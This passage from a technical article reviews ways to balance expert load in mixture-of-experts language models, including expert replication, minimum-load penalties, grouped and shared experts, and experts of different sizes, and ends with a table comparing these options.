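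Copies also take up memory. EPLB, a widely used balancing system, puts at least one extra expert per layer on every processor. Zhao and colleagues found that more than 16 copies per layer brought little further improvement, and that some layers hardly needed any. Their system, CRAFT, gives copies only to the layers that benefit most. On 64 processors, it handled 14% more requests than EPLB on average, with about a seventh as many copies. On 48 processors running Kimi K2, EPLB's copies reduced the memory left for texts in progress by 75%, and the system handled 46% fewer requests than without copies. CRAFT reduced this memory by only 6% and handled 14% more requests than the system without copies.

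How often a system has to choose new copies depends on how quickly loads change. Zhao and colleagues found that updating the copies about every 20 minutes kept loads fairly even. But in *UltraEP*, Wei, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that which experts were busy changed sharply from batch to batch, so copies based on past loads could make the imbalance worse. Their system chooses new copies for every layer and batch, after the router has picked the experts.

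Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ISER-MoE*, also choose copies afresh each time, although they found that most of the imbalance in a fixed mix of tasks was stable. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the four busiest of 384 experts received 13% of a layer's load on average, when they would have received 1% if loads were equal. In a replay of recorded loads, their method removed 98% to 99% of the excess load on busy processors. On eight processors, the model read prompts 17.4% faster on a mathematics benchmark and 7.2% faster on prompts for AI agents. In a complete system that also generated answers, output rose by only 1.4% to 1.9%.

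Replication also works during training. Each copy calculates gradients from its own tokens, and the system adds them to the original expert's gradients before updating the weights, so the update is the same as if one expert had processed all the tokens. Wei and colleagues trained models 1.42 times as fast on average as with standard software, reaching 94.6% of the speed possible with perfectly even loads. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TopoEP*, report a smaller gain of 6.2% to 11.4% on 32 processors. A few copies may be enough, because *FEPLB* (2026) found that a few busy experts usually cause the imbalance. Letting the system copy just two experts per processor reduced the delay substantially.

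These results greatly weaken the hardware argument for equal usage, at least where processors have fast connections. But they don't show that developers can drop the balancing loss. Wei and colleagues say that replication can't replace it, because the loss also prevents collapse. They analysed training loads from two models, both of which used such a loss. Without one, loads might be much more uneven, and replication would then need more memory and communication.

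### Preventing collapse with a minimum load

To prevent collapse, developers could penalise only loads below a minimum. If m is the minimum and fᵢ is again expert i's share of the tokens, a suitable penalty is

Σ max(0, m − fᵢ)², over all experts i

which is zero once every expert reaches the minimum. (As with the standard loss, training needs a smooth substitute for the counts.)

Suppose the minimum for each expert in the 64-expert example is a tenth of an equal share, or 0.16% of the tokens. This reserves 10% of the tokens and leaves the router free to distribute the other 90%. There is then no penalty for the earlier arrangement in which only the seven most common concepts have their own experts, or for the one that gives 63 concepts their own experts and puts everything else in the last expert. A minimum therefore keeps experts in use but doesn't prevent extreme bundling. A loose maximum,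 such as seven equal shares, would rule out the second arrangement and still allow the first.

*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) limits each of a model's 256 experts to between 0.05% and 0.40% of the tokens. An equal share is 0.39%, so the target is almost uniform. At most six experts can drop to the minimum without pushing others above the maximum. *DeferredSeg* (2026) lets developers set different limits for each expert, but it outlines structures in medical images. Neither paper tests a loose minimum in a language model.

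Some models may not need a usage target. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) made each block of four consecutive layers share one router and removed the balancing loss. They report that usage stayed balanced. Their 0.9-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 12.29, versus 12.91 for an ordinary model trained with the loss. Removing the loss from the ordinary model made its training more erratic, so the shared routers seem to matter.

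However, the smaller model used 4 of its 16 experts per token, so each expert's equal share was 25% of the tokens. Few concepts are that common, so equal usage would have forced little splitting of concepts across experts. A larger version with 16 billion parameters, which used 6 of 64 experts per token, also trained without the loss. It averaged 50.34% over 12 tasks, compared with 48.39% with separate routers.

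An expert that stays idle despite these measures wastes memory but does not necessarily harm predictions. In the simulation by Candocia and colleagues, the surplus experts did not harm them.

### Balancing groups of experts

Another way to balance processors is to divide the experts into groups, one per processor, and select a fixed number from each group for every token. In *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, with 64 experts in four groups and two selected from each group. Every processor then has the same amount of work, even if a whole batch is in German. Within a group, expert loads could follow concept frequencies without slowing the layer down.

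Grouping the experts restricts the router's choices. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose any 8 of 64 experts, but only about 207 million ways to choose two from each of four groups. Every concept also needs experts in every group, and Molodtsov and colleagues warn that different groups may learn the same things. Balancing usage across groups doesn't prevent collapse within a group. When the same researchers tested MoGE, an earlier grouped design, with two experts per group, the router often picked one expert and underused the other.

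They therefore kept the standard balancing loss for individual experts and added two terms. One discourages the router from concentrating its weight on a few of the selected experts, which helps to balance the groups. The other encourages it to prefer some experts clearly over others for each token. Perplexity was 5.6% lower than in an ordinary model of the same size, and expert usage became more even. The variation in loads that they report implies that the effective number of experts rose from roughly 60 to 62.5 out of 64. This result supports grouping as a design, but provides little evidence about whether uneven usage inside groups would help.

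A looser version would keep the fixed number per group for the hardware but require only a minimum load for each expert. Common concepts could then keep their own experts within each group. Molodtsov and colleagues did not test this.

### Shared experts for common material

Many models run shared experts on every token, and these experts are exempt from balancing. Li explains that DeepSeekMoE added them so that the routed experts, which the router chooses between, would not each have to learn the same common knowledge.

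To estimate how much splitting this could prevent, suppose a shared expert takes over the six most common concepts in the 64-expert example, which account for about 25% of tokens. The other 9,994 concepts now make up the whole balanced pool, so each one's frequency in the pool rises by about a third:

| | All 10,000 concepts | Without the six most common |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts above an equal share | 6 | 2 |
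| Most experts that can hold one concept only | 14 | 2 |
| Splitting (bits) | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Bundling (bits) | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Concepts in the last expert, packed by rank | about 1,400 | about 1,100 |

Splitting almost disappears. Some remains because the pool of tokens has shrunk, which makes an equal share smaller, and the seventh and eighth most common concepts now exceed it. The shared expert would have to take over nine concepts to remove all forced splitting. Bundling rises to 4.9 bits because the average now covers only the rarer concepts. Averaged over all tokens, with the removed ones counted as zero, bundling is about 3.7 bits, only slightly less than before, so shared experts do little for rare concepts.

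Even this estimate is a best case. In the usual design, a token that carries a common concept still goes to k routed experts, so it counts towards their loads. The shared expert reduces splitting only if the router can sort the token by some other property, or if the token can skip the routed experts, as the zero-computation experts in LongCat-Flash allow. The shared expert also combines many common concepts, and the routing record does not show which of them it used.

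Shared experts seem to learn common material. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) describes small mixture-of-experts layers trained to imitate one layer of a 70-million-parameter language model. With 256 neurons in total, these layers left 2.97% of the variance unexplained when all neurons were in routed experts, and 2.28% when half were in shared experts. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that Qwen 1.5-MoE needed little beyond its shared experts and one routed expert to recall facts. With only these, the correct answer was among its top ten predictions 82% of the time, and adding more experts raised this to 85%. OLMoE, which has no shared expert, typically needed three routed experts for comparable accuracy.

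A shared expert does not always help, though. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) concludes that it helps when the common part of a task suits it better than it suits the routed experts. Developers disagree about whether to use shared experts. Molodtsov and colleagues left them out, citing earlier findings that shared experts brought no improvement and removed nearly 90% of the possible expert combinations. If 8 of 64 experts are active and one of them is always active, only an eighth of the combinations remain. Li notes that Qwen3-235B-A22B also has no shared expert and relies on balancing over the whole batch so that common abilities can form among the routed experts.

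Shared experts also have a hardware advantage. They need no information from the router, so processors can run them while copies of busy experts are being sent. Peng and colleagues calculated that, in one set-up with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about five copies can be sent while the shared expert runs, but only one while the routed experts run.

### Experts of different sizes

Under equal loads, the experts for rare concepts must cover far more concepts than the others, so it would make sense to give them more parameters. In *Mixture of Diverse Size Experts*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models with eight experts whose hidden layers ranged from 0.5 to 4.5 times the width of the input. They paired a large expert with a small one on each processor so that every pair had the same total size. They kept the standard balancing loss, which pushed each expert towards the same number of tokens and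 each processor towards the same amount of work.

The larger of their two models beat a model with equally sized experts on all nine benchmarks, with similar running times. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, it scored 29.9% and the model with equally sized experts scored 26.5%. Its tokens used slightly larger experts on average, but the extra size does not explain the improvement, because enlarging the equally sized experts by 5% did not lower their model's loss.

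Sun and colleagues argue that larger experts help with tokens that are hard to predict. They chose 180 tokens on which the ordinary model had a high loss, and the new model's loss on them was 0.58 lower on average. But almost any other model would probably have done somewhat better on tokens chosen this way. The routing of these tokens is more informative. The router's first choice was one of the three largest experts about twice as often as one of the three smallest. Hard tokens don't necessarily carry rare concepts, however, so it remains unclear whether the large experts took over the rare concepts.

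Giving experts different sizes could also prevent splitting if developers dropped the equal token target. An expert's work is roughly its number of tokens times its size. In the 64-expert example, an expert for the most common concept would receive 6.5 times an equal share of the tokens, but if it were 6.5 times smaller than average, it would take no longer than the others. This works only if the concept is simple enough for a small expert. In the training runs by Sun and colleagues, the smaller experts received more tokens than the larger ones early on, but the loads had evened out by the end.

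There is still little evidence from large models. In an August 2026 survey, Li lists large-scale verification among the remaining problems for designs with unequal experts.

### Comparing the options

Developers can combine several of these methods. The table shows what each could do without a uniform target for expert usage. The exception is the row for experts of different sizes, which assumes equal token counts, as in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

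| Option | Splitting | Bundling | Speed | Risk of unused experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | Unnecessary for concepts below one processor's share | Remains, because concepts outnumber experts | Good with several experts per processor | Needs a separate safeguard |
| Replication | Unnecessary even for very common concepts | Remains | Good, but copies need memory and fast connections | Needs a separate safeguard |
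| Minimum load | Unnecessary | Can become extreme without a maximum | Needs placement or replication | Low |
| Fixed number per group | Unnecessary within a group, but every concept needs experts in all groups | Remains | Good for any text | Remains within groups |
| Shared experts | Reduced for the most common concepts | Hardly changes for rare concepts | Adds work on every token, but leaves time to send copies | Unchanged for routed experts |
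| Different sizes | Unchanged | Unchanged, but large experts have more room | Good if each processor has the same total size | Low with a balancing loss |
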